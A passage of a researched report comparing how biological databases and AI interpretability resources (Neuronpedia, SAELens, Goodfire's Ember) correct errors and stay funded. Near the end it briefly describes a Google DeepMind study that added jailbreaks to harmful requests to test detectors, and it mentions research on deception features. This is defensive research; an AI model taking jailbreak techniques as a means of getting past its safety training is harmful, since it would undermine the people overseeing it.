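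Only the submitter can correct a record in GenBank and its European and Japanese partner archives, according to Goudey and colleagues. This preserves what each laboratory reported, but a well-known error can stay for years if the submitter has retired or lost interest. In 2008 Bidartondo and many other fungus researchers wrote to *Science* asking GenBank to let third parties annotate its records, because many fungal sequences had the wrong species name. GenBank's managers refused because they didn't think an archive should alter what its contributors had submitted. The submitter-only rule is probably one reason Schnoes and colleagues found that nearly all the wrong entries they rechecked were unchanged.

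In RefSeq, a collection of reference sequences, the maintainers have the right to make corrections. They take a subset of archive records, merge duplicates and re-annotate the results with their own software. They own the new records, so they can fix an error without finding the original submitter. The archive record doesn't change, however, so other people's software can still copy the old description from it.

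Swiss-Prot relies on staff curators. *Benchmarks for measurement of duplicate detection methods in nucleotide databases* lists their steps, which include checking software predictions, reading papers in full and linking each statement to its source. Users can report errors to the curators. *Automatically extracting functionally equivalent proteins from SwissProt* describes a case in which entries from 40 species shared the prefix PROC. In 11 species it stood for protein C, which regulates blood clotting, in 28 for an enzyme that makes an amino acid, and in one for a third protein. Grouping entries by prefix would have mixed these proteins together. After the researchers reported the problem, the curators corrected all the misnamed proteins for a later release.

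Staff time limits this arrangement. According to *eGenPub*, a paper on a text-mining system for UniProt, the curators read a representative set of papers about each protein and concentrate on the most widely studied species. An error in the entry for a protein from an obscure bacterium may therefore go uncorrected for a long time.

Model organism databases, such as FlyBase for the fruit fly and MaizeGDB for maize, serve researchers who work on one species or a group of related species. Their curators know the organism, and their users have a strong reason to report mistakes because their experiments depend on the entries. When a new paper appears, FlyBase also emails its authors to ask which genes and kinds of data it contains. A known error is therefore more likely to reach someone who can judge it, but the correction may not reach databases outside that community.

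### How much volunteers do

Wikipedia's success suggests that volunteers could do much of this work. Since 2019, UniProt has let researchers submit a paper about a protein with a short annotation, and a staff curator reviews each submission. By August 2022, 472 people had made 2,929 submissions, according to *UniProt: the Universal Protein Knowledgebase in 2023*. The database's next progress report, *UniProt* (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024), gives a total of 3,967 submissions covering 3,504 proteins.

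UniProt's main database then had about 246 million records, so volunteers had added to about one in 70,000. Nobody has studied most of those proteins, so Swiss-Prot, which had 568,002 records in 2022, is a fairer basis for comparison. Volunteers had added to roughly 1,180 of its records, or 0.2 percent. Submissions also slowed, from about 980 a year in the first three years to about 520 a year in the next two.

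These counts cover additions of every kind, so they don't show how many errors volunteers corrected. The contributions are still useful, and some added experimental information about proteins that had been named only "Uncharacterized protein". But volunteers have not replaced the staff, who must review each submission. UniProt plans to find relevant papers by text mining and ask their authors for help. It is also exploring whether language models can draft annotations for those authors to check.

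### Evidence codes

Since nobody can check every annotation, users need to know what supports each one. The Gene Ontology attaches a short evidence code to every annotation. *Functional unknomics* describes a database called Unknome, which estimates how much biologists know about each protein. It gives annotations different weights according to their codes:

| Code | What supports the annotation | Weight in Unknome |
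|---|---|---|
| IDA | A direct laboratory test | 0.8 |
| IMP | The effect of a mutation | 0.8 |
| ISS | Similarity to another sequence or structure | 0.5 |
| TAS | An author's statement that a reader can trace to its source | 0.9 |
| IC | A curator's inference from other annotations | 1.0 |
| ND | Nothing: a curator looked and found no data | 0.0 |

Another code, IEA, marks annotations that software made without a curator's review. Many users filter these out before an enrichment analysis. Researchers who test function-prediction software often accept only annotations with experimental codes as the right answers. Filtering out IEA annotations leaves little-studied species with very few, because software supplies nearly all of theirs.

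The codes record the kind of evidence but not its quality, so a careless experiment gets the same code as a careful one. Unknome's makers chose its weights by their own judgement, and another user might reasonably object to ranking a curator's inference above a direct test. The codes let that user choose different weights without looking up every annotation again.

UniProt tags individual statements in a similar way. A tag such as {ECO:0000269|PubMed:12214233} contains a code for the type of evidence and the paper's PubMed ID. If a rule produced the statement, the tag links to the rule. An answer in the forum thread *Where/how do proteins with "-like" in their names get their names?* shows how to follow such a link and then find the protein's earlier name in the entry's history.

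Software should write these evidence tags from its own records. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes a language model trained to write UniProt-style annotations, including the tags. Even when the model's descriptions closely matched the curators', its tags were almost never right and would have sent readers to the wrong paper.

### A language model names proteins

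In 2022 UniProt began using ProtNLM, a language model from Google Research, to name proteins that its other systems could not. This is the closest biological parallel to machine-written feature labels. ProtNLM takes a protein's amino acid sequence and writes a name for the protein.

UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022), an interview with Andreea Gane of Google, explains how the team built and tested a model that names proteins. The team trained it on sequences and names from both Swiss-Prot and the machine-annotated TrEMBL, after removing or tidying unsuitable names. Curators evaluated the model's output, and the team used their feedback in later versions. Gane said the hardest part was that one protein can have several correct names, so a mismatch with the database doesn't prove the model wrong. For proteins that nobody has studied, even an expert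 may be unable to tell whether a name is correct.

Users can find out which names came from ProtNLM, and a public notebook lets them query one of its models. The notebook shows the model's ten best guesses, with the model's likelihood score for each. A second notebook searches for the predicted name in the entries for that protein and its relatives, as a rough form of independent support.

UniProt has also replaced names as the method improved. One release after the launch, it began combining predictions from several models, some of which also used the organism's name. A protein got a new name if the new prediction scored higher than the old one. This rule is simple to apply to millions of entries, but it relies on the models' own confidence.

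*Uncovering new families and folds in the natural protein universe* independently tested the first release. A model that is guessing should give unrelated names to closely related proteins, so the researchers grouped proteins by similarity and compared groups that had almost no known functions with well-annotated ones. The average diversity of names was 19 percent in the unknown groups and 10 percent in the well-annotated ones. In one group of 53 proteins with the same predicted fold, the names included an integrase, part of an energy-producing enzyme and a component of a molecular motor. The named proteins do such different jobs that most of the names had to be wrong.

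Starting with the first release of 2023, UniProt raised the confidence threshold and added an automatic search for supporting evidence, and many proteins with invented names went back to being labeled "uncharacterized". UniProt had planned to name 55 million proteins with the model, and EMBL-EBI's *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation* announced over 40 million new names. By 2024 the figure was about 28 million. The stricter rules probably explain much of the drop, though UniProt was also limiting redundant entries at the time.

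The correction did not automatically reach every copy. MaizeGDB had used the first release to make files of ProtNLM names for maize proteins, and last updated them in October 2022, before UniProt tightened its rules. UniProt may since have removed some of those names, but a maize researcher who uses the files won't see the change.

Newer models have not removed the need for such checks. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly suggested the function of a plant protein whose database name revealed little about it. However, a preprint had described that protein family eight months before the structure came out, so the model may have learned the answer from its training data. The model also assigned another enzyme to the wrong family. If an annotation were tagged only with the model's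 name, users would not know whether the model had analysed the sequence or recalled a paper.

### The rules on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia lets users add labels, but it has no published procedure for deciding which labels are wrong. Under its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), users can write explanations, vote on them and be credited by username. They can also delete their own data by sending an email. The terms forbid abuse of the voting system and warn that nothing on the site is guaranteed to be correct. They do not specify who may rescore or remove another person's label, or how to challenge one.

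Users can also ask a language model for a new label. Some feature pages record the labelling method, the model and the user who requested the label. Neuronpedia's page for one Llama Scope feature attributes the label "phrases related to community engagement and support" to GPT-4o-mini and an automatic account named "bot". But its page for a Qwen3 1.7B feature labelled "say delete" lists both the method and the model as "unknown".

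Neuronpedia's *Support & Contact* sends users to GitHub for specific bugs, Slack for quick questions and email for urgent or private matters. It lists no separate channel for reporting wrong labels. Neuronpedia's code repository had 72 open issues in April 2026, but these can include feature requests and software faults, so the count is a poor measure of problems with labels. The maintainers control additions to the public store, and anyone who wants to add a dictionary's data has to contact them.

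The resulting system keeps old labels, as an archive does, and lets users add better ones without permission, as a wiki does. But a wrong label can stay beside a right one indefinitely, and newcomers have little help in choosing between them. Anyone can also run a separate copy of the platform with their own labels, and corrections made there may never reach the main site.

### What the crowdsourcing game produced

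Half of the more than 10,000 explanations that players submitted to Neuronpedia's 2023 game scored higher than GPT-4's, but GPT-4 was a weak baseline. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the scoring method, acknowledged that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than those written by humans. Players could also see whether they had beaten the high score and adjust their wording to suit the scorer. An explanation that beat GPT-4's was better at predicting the neuron's activity, but it could still be wrong.

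In the forum thread *working on neuronpedia*, the developer said scoring cost $0.24 per explanation and told a player who had run out of attempts to come back the next day. At that price, scoring 10,000 explanations once would cost $2,400. EleutherAI, the research group behind the delphi library, later estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those rates, a researcher could label about 280 features with Llama or 40 with Claude for the price of scoring one player's explanation.

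Lin ended the game in early 2024 because it served only one part of one research question, and he wanted Neuronpedia to help more researchers with a wider range of work. The game had shown that volunteers could write competitive explanations, but the 10,000 it produced were only 0.02 percent of the 50 million on the site a year later. As at UniProt, volunteers' time would probably do more good on a few important entries than on random ones.

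### A joint report by five organisations

Researchers can also coordinate by testing shared methods together. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode (which runs Neuronpedia) published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. Lin (2025) announced it in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, along with new software and openly available cross-layer transcoders.

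Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe several independent versions of Anthropic's attribution graph method. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship built one, EleutherAI another, and Goodfire a third for internal use. These versions reproduced many of the original findings on smaller, open models. When Gemma 2 2B completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, its graph showed a path through features for Texas to features that promote "Austin", as well as a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

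The report includes failures that separate groups might have left out of their own papers. Skip transcoders reconstructed GPT-2's computations more accurately than ordinary per-layer ones, but mostly did no better on a test of how much of the computation a graph captures. Earlier researchers had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, but the graphs instead showed narrow features for particular combinations of numbers. In many graphs, the features missed so much of the computation that the researchers could not trace the important steps.

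This sort of collaboration is good at finding faults in a method, because several groups can tell a general problem from a bug in one group's code. It doesn't correct the wrong labels that turn up every day, because that requires someone who is still responsible for them after the report comes out.

### What better rules would cost

Tags showing the evidence behind each label would be among the easiest improvements, since Neuronpedia already records the method and model for many labels. A basic set could include separate tags for labels that a model wrote using top examples, labels tested on new text, labels checked by a person, and labels supported by a steering experiment. Tags would stop users from mistaking an untested label for a tested one, though they would not make any label more accurate. Teams could also use the tags to exclude labels written by models trained on public labels,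 which would prevent a feedback loop.

The most useful tag might be an equivalent of ND, for features in which a checker looked for a pattern and found none. Most of the features in Meng and colleagues' hand check would get this tag. Maintainers could find many such features by adapting the consistency test for ProtNLM. They would label each feature twice, using different passages, and flag it if the two labels had nothing in common. At the prices EleutherAI quoted, a second set of labels for a dictionary of 262,000 features would cost about $230 to $1,500. Agreement would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

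Flagged features could then disappear from the default search but remain available by number. UniProt has recently done something similar. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026) report in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* that 125.9 million entries last appeared in the main database in 2025 and are now in its archive. They warn that unusual proteins are harder to find there. An unusual feature could also become harder to find if the checker failed to recognise its pattern.

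A small curated tier would take much more work. If checking a feature takes ten minutes, one person could check 1,000 in about a month of full-time work. Swiss-Prot holds about 0.25 percent of UniProt's records. The same share of 60 million features would be 150,000, or more than 12 years of work for one person. The best candidates are features that published papers cite and those that appear in searches for words such as "deception", because errors there can do the most harm. Curators would catch labels that don't fit, and could also record which other features have the same meaning. However, the tier could draw more attention to features that are already popular, and much of the work would lose its value when researchers moved to another dictionary.

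Each entry in a public correction log needs only a date, the old and new wording, the reason and the name of the person who made the change. Software could record most of this automatically. The log would prevent silent changes, and if other programs could read it, people with copies of the database could apply the same corrections. With such a log, MaizeGDB could have learned which ProtNLM names UniProt had withdrawn.

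The log would be more useful if research teams could submit corrections in bulk, such as the labels that Meng and colleagues filtered out before training their model. Under the US National Center for Biotechnology Information's *Protein Family Models*, trusted outsiders can supply large numbers of naming rules, which enter the system with limited precedence. Staff can then test the rules further and promote the good ones. Neuronpedia could similarly accept a team's rejected labels as warnings at first, then as corrections after a sample check.

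Retraction notices are harder because they have to reach people who no longer visit the original page. The creators of the image datasets DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M took them down in 2019 after criticism about privacy and surveillance. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) found that copies and modified versions stayed available, and that machine-learning researchers kept publishing papers that used them. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) also found that withdrawn datasets stayed in circulation, and that makers had no consistent way of announcing a withdrawal. It proposed that makers publish their reasons and a timetable, and that the field keep a central list of withdrawn datasets.

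These cases may overstate the problem for labels. Many researchers kept using the image datasets because they were still technically useful, whereas few people would knowingly keep a wrong label. But as with the datasets, a notice on Neuronpedia's website will not change the copies people have already downloaded.

More users would see a warning if the loading library, SAELens, printed it whenever someone loaded a faulty dictionary. This would take little programming, but people who had pinned an old version of the library would miss the warning. To reach researchers who have already published work using the dictionary, someone would have to search papers for its name and the feature number, then email each author. This might take a few days for one popular dictionary, if the papers gave exact identifiers.

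## Who pays for shared resources, and what happens when the money stops?

Checking labels, keeping a correction log and warning past users all take staff time, and few shared resources have a steady income to pay for it. Biologists have run public databases long enough to show how often they close, why, and what their users lose. Public interpretability artifacts are a few years old, but one company has already withdrawn the service that offered its feature labels.

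### Why free resources are hard to fund

Economists call a free database a public good because serving one more user costs almost nothing and people can use it without helping to pay for it. Suppose a database costs $2 million a year and 4,000 laboratories use it, so each one's share is $500. If it saves each laboratory $1,500 worth of work, it is worth three times its cost. But a laboratory that refuses to pay keeps its $500 and loses nothing as long as the others pay, so voluntary contributions tend to fall short. The owner could charge for access instead, but that would shut out a student who needs the database once and would cost almost nothing to serve.

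Funding agencies are also tempted to let others pay, because a database supported by one agency also serves scientists in countries that contribute nothing to it. Cochrane explains in *Why securing the sustainability of biodata resources has never been more important* that scientists and engineers usually built these resources for their own communities. Researchers around the world came to depend on them, but funders did not cooperate on the same scale. Many of the most heavily used databases still rely on short-term grants from a few agencies.

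Grant reviewers also tend to prefer new discoveries to maintenance, such as correcting thousands of old records. A database's managers can point to its usage, but this is hard to prove because researchers often use a database without citing it. *25 Years of Molecular Biology Databases* (Imker, 2018) describes a comparison in which formal citations fell short of mentions in the text of papers by 11 percent for one protein database and 28 percent for another. Citations also build up slowly, so a new database has few when its first grant runs out. Imker also cites a survey of more than 200 database providers, in which over 90 percent had less than three years of funding secured.

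Short grants make a database more likely to lose its funding, because they have to be renewed more often. A database funded by three-year grants needs four renewals to last 15 years. If each renewal has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of getting all four is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. With one-year grants, it would need 14 renewals, and the chance would be about 4 percent.

### How long biological databases last

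Attwood and colleagues (2015) followed 326 biological databases over 18 years. More than 60 percent shut down, another 14 percent stayed online as archives that nobody updated, and about a quarter were still active. Most of the surviving databases were important to their institution's main work and received core funding from that institution.

Imker used a larger sample, testing the web addresses of nearly all the 1,727 databases described in the annual database issue of the journal *Nucleic Acids Research* between 1991 and 2016. Among databases that first appeared after 2001, the share still available fell by 3.8 percentage points for each year of age, which implies 43 percent after 15 years. Of the databases that appeared between 1991 and 2001, 39.5 percent still worked.

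The two studies agree fairly well, though neither covers a random sample. The journal accepts only well-curated databases, and its editors have threatened to reject new databases from senior authors who neglect an existing one, so ordinary databases probably do worse. But a test of web addresses can miss a database that has moved or merged with another.

Highly cited databases survive more often. In Imker's data, 80 percent of those in the most-cited group were still available, compared with 44 percent in the least-cited group. Part of this gap may exist because people stop citing a database once it is gone.

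New databases keep arriving. Imker counted 104 a year between 2002 and 2016 and offered two interpretations: the number that biologists can sustain is growing slowly, or it has reached a ceiling and old databases must close to make room for new ones. The online catalogue of *Nucleic Acids Research* gives some support to the second. *The 2023 Nucleic Acids Research Database Issue* reports that the catalogue added 92 resources and removed 96 that had closed, for a total of 1,764. This is only one year, and some of the 96 may have closed earlier. But researchers still find it easier to start databases than to keep them going, and *The 2026 Nucleic Acids Research database issue* (Rigden and Fernández, 2025) reports 84 papers on new databases in that year's issue.

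### Swiss-Prot gets an institute

In 1996 Swiss-Prot, the hand-checked protein database, nearly closed. Expasy's *SWISS-PROT funding crisis* (1996) explains that the University of Geneva and the European Bioinformatics Institute had asked the European Union for core funding, but the proposal failed. The staff had about two months to find another source before they lost their jobs.

They appealed to their users by email and on their website, and thousands of scientists sent messages of support. SIB, the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, estimates that there were around 100,000 users at the time. Swiss politicians arranged two years of interim funding, and the authorities recommended a publicly funded foundation as a permanent home. Five researchers founded SIB for this purpose in March 1998.

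Swiss-Prot has stayed free for academic users ever since, and companies, which at first paid a licence fee, can now use it free too. It is now part of UniProt, which SIB runs with European and American partners, and it still relies on grants. *European Commission grants €57 million to critical open data resources* (Allueva y Álava, 2026) reports that UniProt will get €30 million of that sum, so the European Union has become a major supporter thirty years after turning Swiss-Prot down. An institute can at least keep its staff together while they look for the next grant.

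The crisis also shows how much a database's funding depends on how well known it is. Three hundred specialists can't send a minister as many emails as 100,000 users can, even if the specialists have no alternative to the database.

### TAIR and KEGG charge their users

The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR) is a database on thale cress, the standard laboratory species in plant genetics. The US National Science Foundation paid for most of it, then phased out its grant. TAIR's staff moved the database to a new non-profit company, Phoenix Bioinformatics, which sells subscriptions to universities, companies and individuals. People without a subscription can view a limited number of pages, and the company releases new data to everyone after about a year. Subscriptions have kept TAIR's curators working, but researchers at institutions that don't subscribe have to rely on older data.

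KEGG, the Japanese database of metabolic pathways, began charging for bulk downloads in 2011 as its government funding shrank, but kept its website free for academic users. By 2017, public money covered only about a tenth of its running costs, even though its papers had the second-highest citation count in Imker's study, with 16,832.

The charge for downloads also affected people who were never billed. Many programs for enrichment analysis, which looks for biological processes in a list of genes, rely on a local copy of KEGG. The developers of one widely used package, KEGG.db, could not freely redistribute newer data, so for years their users got pathway data from 2011. Access fees can therefore leave outdated copies in use even when the database itself is up to date.

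### FlyBase loses its grant

Funding for FlyBase, the fruit fly database, looked secure. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded it $2,127,948 for 2024 under a grant due to run until January 2029, according to the record for NIH's *FlyBase* project. Harvard University held the grant and passed parts of it to teams at Indiana University and the University of Cambridge.

In May 2025 the NIH terminated all its grants to Harvard during a dispute between the government and the university. According to a letter from FlyBase to its users, all three FlyBase teams lost their NIH money at once. Harvard paid its FlyBase staff for some months, then refused an extension and laid off all eight. The termination also stopped the user fees that FlyBase had been collecting through Harvard as a second source of income.

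Brian Calvi, who leads the Indiana team, expected the website to stay up but "quickly get stale" without further work (The Transmitter, *Harvard University lays off fly database team*). Donors, including the Wellcome Trust, the Genetics Society of America, individual fly researchers and a charity called the Navigation Fund, prevented this for a time, and in October FlyBase (2025) announced that it could operate for another year. Several long-serving staff had already left. A judge had ruled in September that the government acted unconstitutionally in cancelling Harvard's funding, but the grant's lead scientist still had no news about FlyBase's share when The Transmitter published *Fly database secures funding for another year but future remains in flux*.

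FlyBase (2026) reported in March that its US funding was back but that the NIH had ended the Cambridge team's share. The NIH had stopped letting American grant holders pass money to foreign partners in this way. The Cambridge team did most of the work of adding new findings from papers.

That team now asks laboratories for £200, €200 or $250 a year for each fly researcher they employ, so a laboratory with eight would pay $2,000. Replacing the whole 2024 award would take fees for about 8,500 researchers, though Cambridge's share of the award is smaller. FlyBase warns that without enough contributions the database "will become frozen in its current state".

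FlyBase was still being updated in late 2026. It published a new release in June, and the contents list of its *Papers with technical advances* runs to November. But its tool for finding similar DNA sequences is unavailable, and its website sends users to the Alliance of Genome Resources, a platform shared by several model organism databases. FlyBase aims to move fully into the Alliance by 2028. This should lower its costs, though curators will still have to read the papers.

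*Sustainability during instability* (Imker, 2025) reports similar pressure at nine other long-standing databases that had received US federal money. Their managers described sudden cuts, more competition for grants and time lost to fundraising. They expected that closures would also scatter expertise that would be hard to reassemble.

### An attempt at shared international funding

The Global Biodata Coalition, a forum in which research funders try to coordinate their support for databases, has designated 52 databases as core resources. According to its *Safeguarding Global Biodata Resources in a Challenging Funding Landscape*, US federal agencies help pay for 32 of them and are the primary or critical funder of 26. A change in US policy can therefore endanger half of these core resources.

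Global Biodata Coalition's *GBC Letter of Understanding* (2026), an informal, non-binding agreement, sets out the coalition's terms. It estimates that funders spend at least $600 million a year on biological databases and probably over $600 billion on life sciences research. If both rough figures are right, spending on databases equals about 0.1 percent of spending on research. Members pay the coalition according to the size of their research budgets, from $30,000 a year for the smallest to $300,000 for those that spend $5 billion or more. This money supports the coalition's secretariat, not the databases. If twenty of the largest funders joined, their minimum contributions would total $6 million a year, about 1 percent of the estimated spending on databases.

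A 2018 proposal from researchers at SIB would go much further. They suggested that every agency set aside a fixed share of its research grants for an agreed list of databases. In the Global Biodata Coalition's *Innovative Funding Models for a Sustainable Biodata Future*, the coalition's then director explains that the researchers estimated less than 1 percent would cover the core resources worldwide. For an agency with a $5 billion research budget, that could mean up to $50 million a year instead of $300,000. The director expects such a fund to be very hard to set up, because its members would have to agree on which databases qualify and many governments prefer to spend research money at home. A more radical proposal would require each organisation to support databases and let organisations trade these obligations, much as companies trade pollution permits.

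So far the coalition has produced a list, a white paper with nine principles for joint funding, and plans for pilot projects in 2026. Its secretariat itself relies on a five-year grant from the European Commission. According to CORDIS, the Commission's project database, the grant is meant partly to free databases from dependence on single funders. These efforts did not protect FlyBase. The coalition can show agencies how much they are affected by one another's decisions, but it has no fund for rescuing databases.

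### Neuronpedia and SAELens

Interpretability's shared resources began with small grants. In July 2023, two donors gave Neuronpedia its first outside money, $2,500, through Manifund, a charity that lets chosen individuals give away part of its budget. They also gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who had been working without pay from an institution. That grant covered six months, in which he released the SAELens library and worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope. This account comes from a fundraising appeal in which Manifund picked its best results, so it doesn't show that small grants usually turn out this well.

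Neuronpedia later got money from three philanthropic funds concerned with risks from AI (the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund) and from OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants programme. The Long-Term Future Fund's support was for one year. Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, collects donations through a fiscal host called Ashgro, which holds the money and handles the paperwork so that Decode's very small team doesn't have to run its own charity.

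Much of the field depends on SAELens, but its team is small and its funding base is narrow, so each departure is serious. Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. In 2025 a donor on Manifund fully funded David Chanin's proposal to work on SAELens, after inviting him to apply. The donor was sorry that Curt, who had the main research background at Decode, had decided to move on, and hoped Chanin's experience would fill the gap. Chanin is also listed as a donor on Decode's fundraising page.

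The wider field is not short of money. Manifund's appeal also mentions a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, to one AI safety research organisation. But most programmes pay for research, as in biology. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropy, offered between $300,000 and $1 million for projects of one to three years in *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. Applicants had to develop new methods for detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in AI models, so a proposal to spend three years correcting old labels would have been a poor fit. The programme also offers computing resources and help from software engineers, which could support a dictionary made for a funded project.

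The US National Science Foundation funds the National Deep Inference Fabric, which is led by researchers at Northeastern University and is the clearest case of government support for shared infrastructure. It runs large open models on shared hardware and lets researchers elsewhere read and change the models' activations. People who can't afford the hardware can then use an existing dictionary on a large model, but the project doesn't pay anyone to maintain the dictionary or its labels.

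Companies pay for most of the expensive work. Google and Alibaba used their own computing time to make Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope, then gave away the results. The files can last as long as someone stores them, but neither company has to answer questions, fix labels or make dictionaries for its next model.

### Goodfire withdraws its service

At the end of 2024 Goodfire opened a hosted service called Ember, built on its dictionaries for Meta's Llama models. Users could search features by label, strengthen or suppress them, and see how the model's answers changed. They could also let a function called AutoSteer pick the features. In January 2025 the company published the dictionaries' weights for anyone to download. The dictionaries cover layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B.

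That download did not include the labels. On the Hugging Face page for the larger dictionary, Goodfire directed people who wanted labels to Ember. A researcher with only the weights could compute whether a feature was active but had no description of it.

The download also lacked some features. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that the company removed about 30 percent of the features from the 8B dictionary and 3.5 percent from the 70B one. These included dead features and those Goodfire considered harmful, mostly graphic descriptions of crimes. Safety researchers could request the missing features by email.

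In February 2026 Goodfire added a one-line notice to that post saying it had deprecated the demonstration interface and the API. The notice gives no reason and doesn't mention an archive of the labels.

| Part | Where researchers got it | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary weights | Download from Hugging Face | Not covered by the notice; existing copies still work |
| Goodfire's labels | Ember | Goodfire no longer supports the service |
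| Steering tools, including AutoSteer | Ember | The same; researchers have to write their own |
| Removed features | By email to Goodfire | Still dependent on the company's agreement |
| Searchable explanations | Neuronpedia | Separate from Goodfire's service |

Neuronpedia had added the 70B dictionary before the withdrawal. In January 2026, its *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* page offered feature pages and a search of explanations, but users could not run new text through the dictionary there. The page does not show who wrote the explanations. If Goodfire did, Neuronpedia preserved what the company's Ember service had offered. If Neuronpedia generated its own, a search for "deception" may now return different features from the ones Ember's users found.

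This matters for the two studies of deception features described earlier, DeLeeuw and colleagues' game with snails and slugs and Berg and colleagues' questions about consciousness. Both chose features from Goodfire's dictionary by their labels. Critics can still repeat the experiments with the published weights, but they need the feature numbers, because a label alone may no longer lead to the right feature. They also need to know how far each steering setting moved the activations, since a setting such as −0.6 appears to be on Ember's own scale. Without that information, a failed replication could just mean that the second team steered more or less strongly than the first.

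Goodfire announced a new round of investment in the same month, so it had not run out of money. Its website now advertises Silico, a platform for designing AI models. A company can drop a research service because a different product looks more promising, so its good finances give the service's users little reassurance. The decision may have made good business sense. The weakness was in the original arrangement, which let anyone copy the weights but relied on Goodfire alone to keep the labels available.

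### OpenAI Microscope

In 2020, OpenAI announced Microscope, a catalogue that gave every neuron in several vision models its own link. OpenAI planned to add more models and techniques "in the coming months" but did not commit to keeping the links working for any period. Several people behind the project have since left, including Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic. It is unclear whether Microscope still works in late 2026, so links to it in papers may no longer work.

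Losing Microscope would do less damage than losing Goodfire's labels. The vision models and the software that drew the images are open source, and OpenAI estimated that drawing them systematically takes hundreds of GPU hours, so another group could remake the collection fairly cheaply. Papers that identify a neuron by model and number, such as 4c:447 in InceptionV1, would still make sense without the link. Machine-written labels are harder to replace exactly, because a language model asked to describe the same feature again will often word it differently.

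### Comparing the ways to pay

These cases differ in how long the money lasts, who can use the resource, and whether the funders have a stake in what researchers find.

| Who pays | Examples | Stability | Access | Independence from AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One government agency | FlyBase until 2025 | Good until the agency changes course | Free | High |
| A public institute with several funders | Swiss-Prot since 1998 | The best record of these cases | Free, though companies paid at first | High |
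| Subscribers | TAIR; KEGG downloads | Fairly good with many committed users | Limited or delayed | High, unless laboratories are the main customers |
| Voluntary contributors | FlyBase's Cambridge team | Uncertain from year to year | Free | High if no donor dominates |
| Philanthropic funds | Neuronpedia, SAELens | Short grants and a tiny staff | Free | Mixed |
| The model's developer | Gemma Scope, Qwen-Scope | Files can last; support may not | Free | Low |
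| A company selling tools | Goodfire's Ember | Depends on the company's plans | Through the company's service | Fairly high for another firm's model |

In interpretability, unlike in biology, the company that makes the object of study often funds the shared resources and decides which layers get a dictionary, what text the dictionary is trained on and which models outsiders can examine. Google has published dictionaries for its open Gemma models, but not for Gemini, its main commercial model. Even without bad faith, a company that publishes only what is convenient will leave gaps, and these may include the behaviour that safety researchers most want to study.

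Philanthropic money reduces this dependence without removing it. Manifund reports that many of its best grant-givers have worked at AI laboratories, and in 2026 it is asking such people to put in some of their own money. Employees can disagree with their employers, and such a grant gives a company no control over a database. But a fund whose donors mostly hold shares in two or three AI companies could shrink when those companies do badly, and its grant-givers might hesitate to support work that embarrasses those companies. Neuronpedia also relies on companies for most of the dictionaries it hosts, no matter who pays its staff.

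Subscriptions would suit interpretability less well than plant genetics. TAIR's subscribers need the same species year after year, while interpretability researchers move to new models and may not want to pay for labels of old ones. Many of these researchers are students or volunteers. Charging only companies would avoid shutting them out, but it would make the laboratories the main customers.

Storage is a small part of the cost. At about two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical cloud price, keeping one copy of Neuronpedia's 4 terabytes of public data costs around $80 a month, or under $1,000 a year, before download charges. One engineer's salary is at least a hundred times as much. When the money stops, a second organisation can usually afford to save the files if their licence allows it, but paying people to correct them is much harder.

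A version of SIB's proposal could help with that. If funders set aside 1 percent of every interpretability grant for shared resources, a $1 million grant would contribute $10,000, enough to store a copy of Neuronpedia's data for about ten years or employ an engineer for a few weeks. A hundred such grants would raise $1 million, which could support a small permanent team if the funders agreed on who should employ it.

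## Should these artifacts be preserved or treated as disposable?

A dictionary is cheap to store, but correcting its labels and keeping its web pages working costs more. Whether that work is worth paying for depends on how long people will need the dictionary, which may be only a year or two.

### Why a dictionary goes out of date

A dictionary describes one model, and researchers switch models quickly. Qwen-Scope, which covers Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, appeared on Neuronpedia in May 2026. By mid-November, three of the projects described below were already using Qwen3.6.

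Generating a new label is also far cheaper than having a person check and correct an old one. At the price EleutherAI quoted for Llama 3.1, labelling a feature costs about a tenth of a cent. If a person paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking a label, that costs $10, more than 10,000 times as much. Anyone can use the open-source pipeline from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* to relabel a dictionary when a better model comes out. AI agents can already propose a label, test it on new text and revise it. If agents also make training cheaper, a group could train a new dictionary for each project and delete it afterwards.

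Some researchers have a more basic doubt, which is whether dictionaries are the right tool at all.

### Google DeepMind compares dictionaries with simple probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs help with the practical task of recognising when a user wants something harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. They added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get past a model's safety training, to some harmful requests, and they wrote harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous question contains. The final test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that did not appear in the 4,046 training examples.

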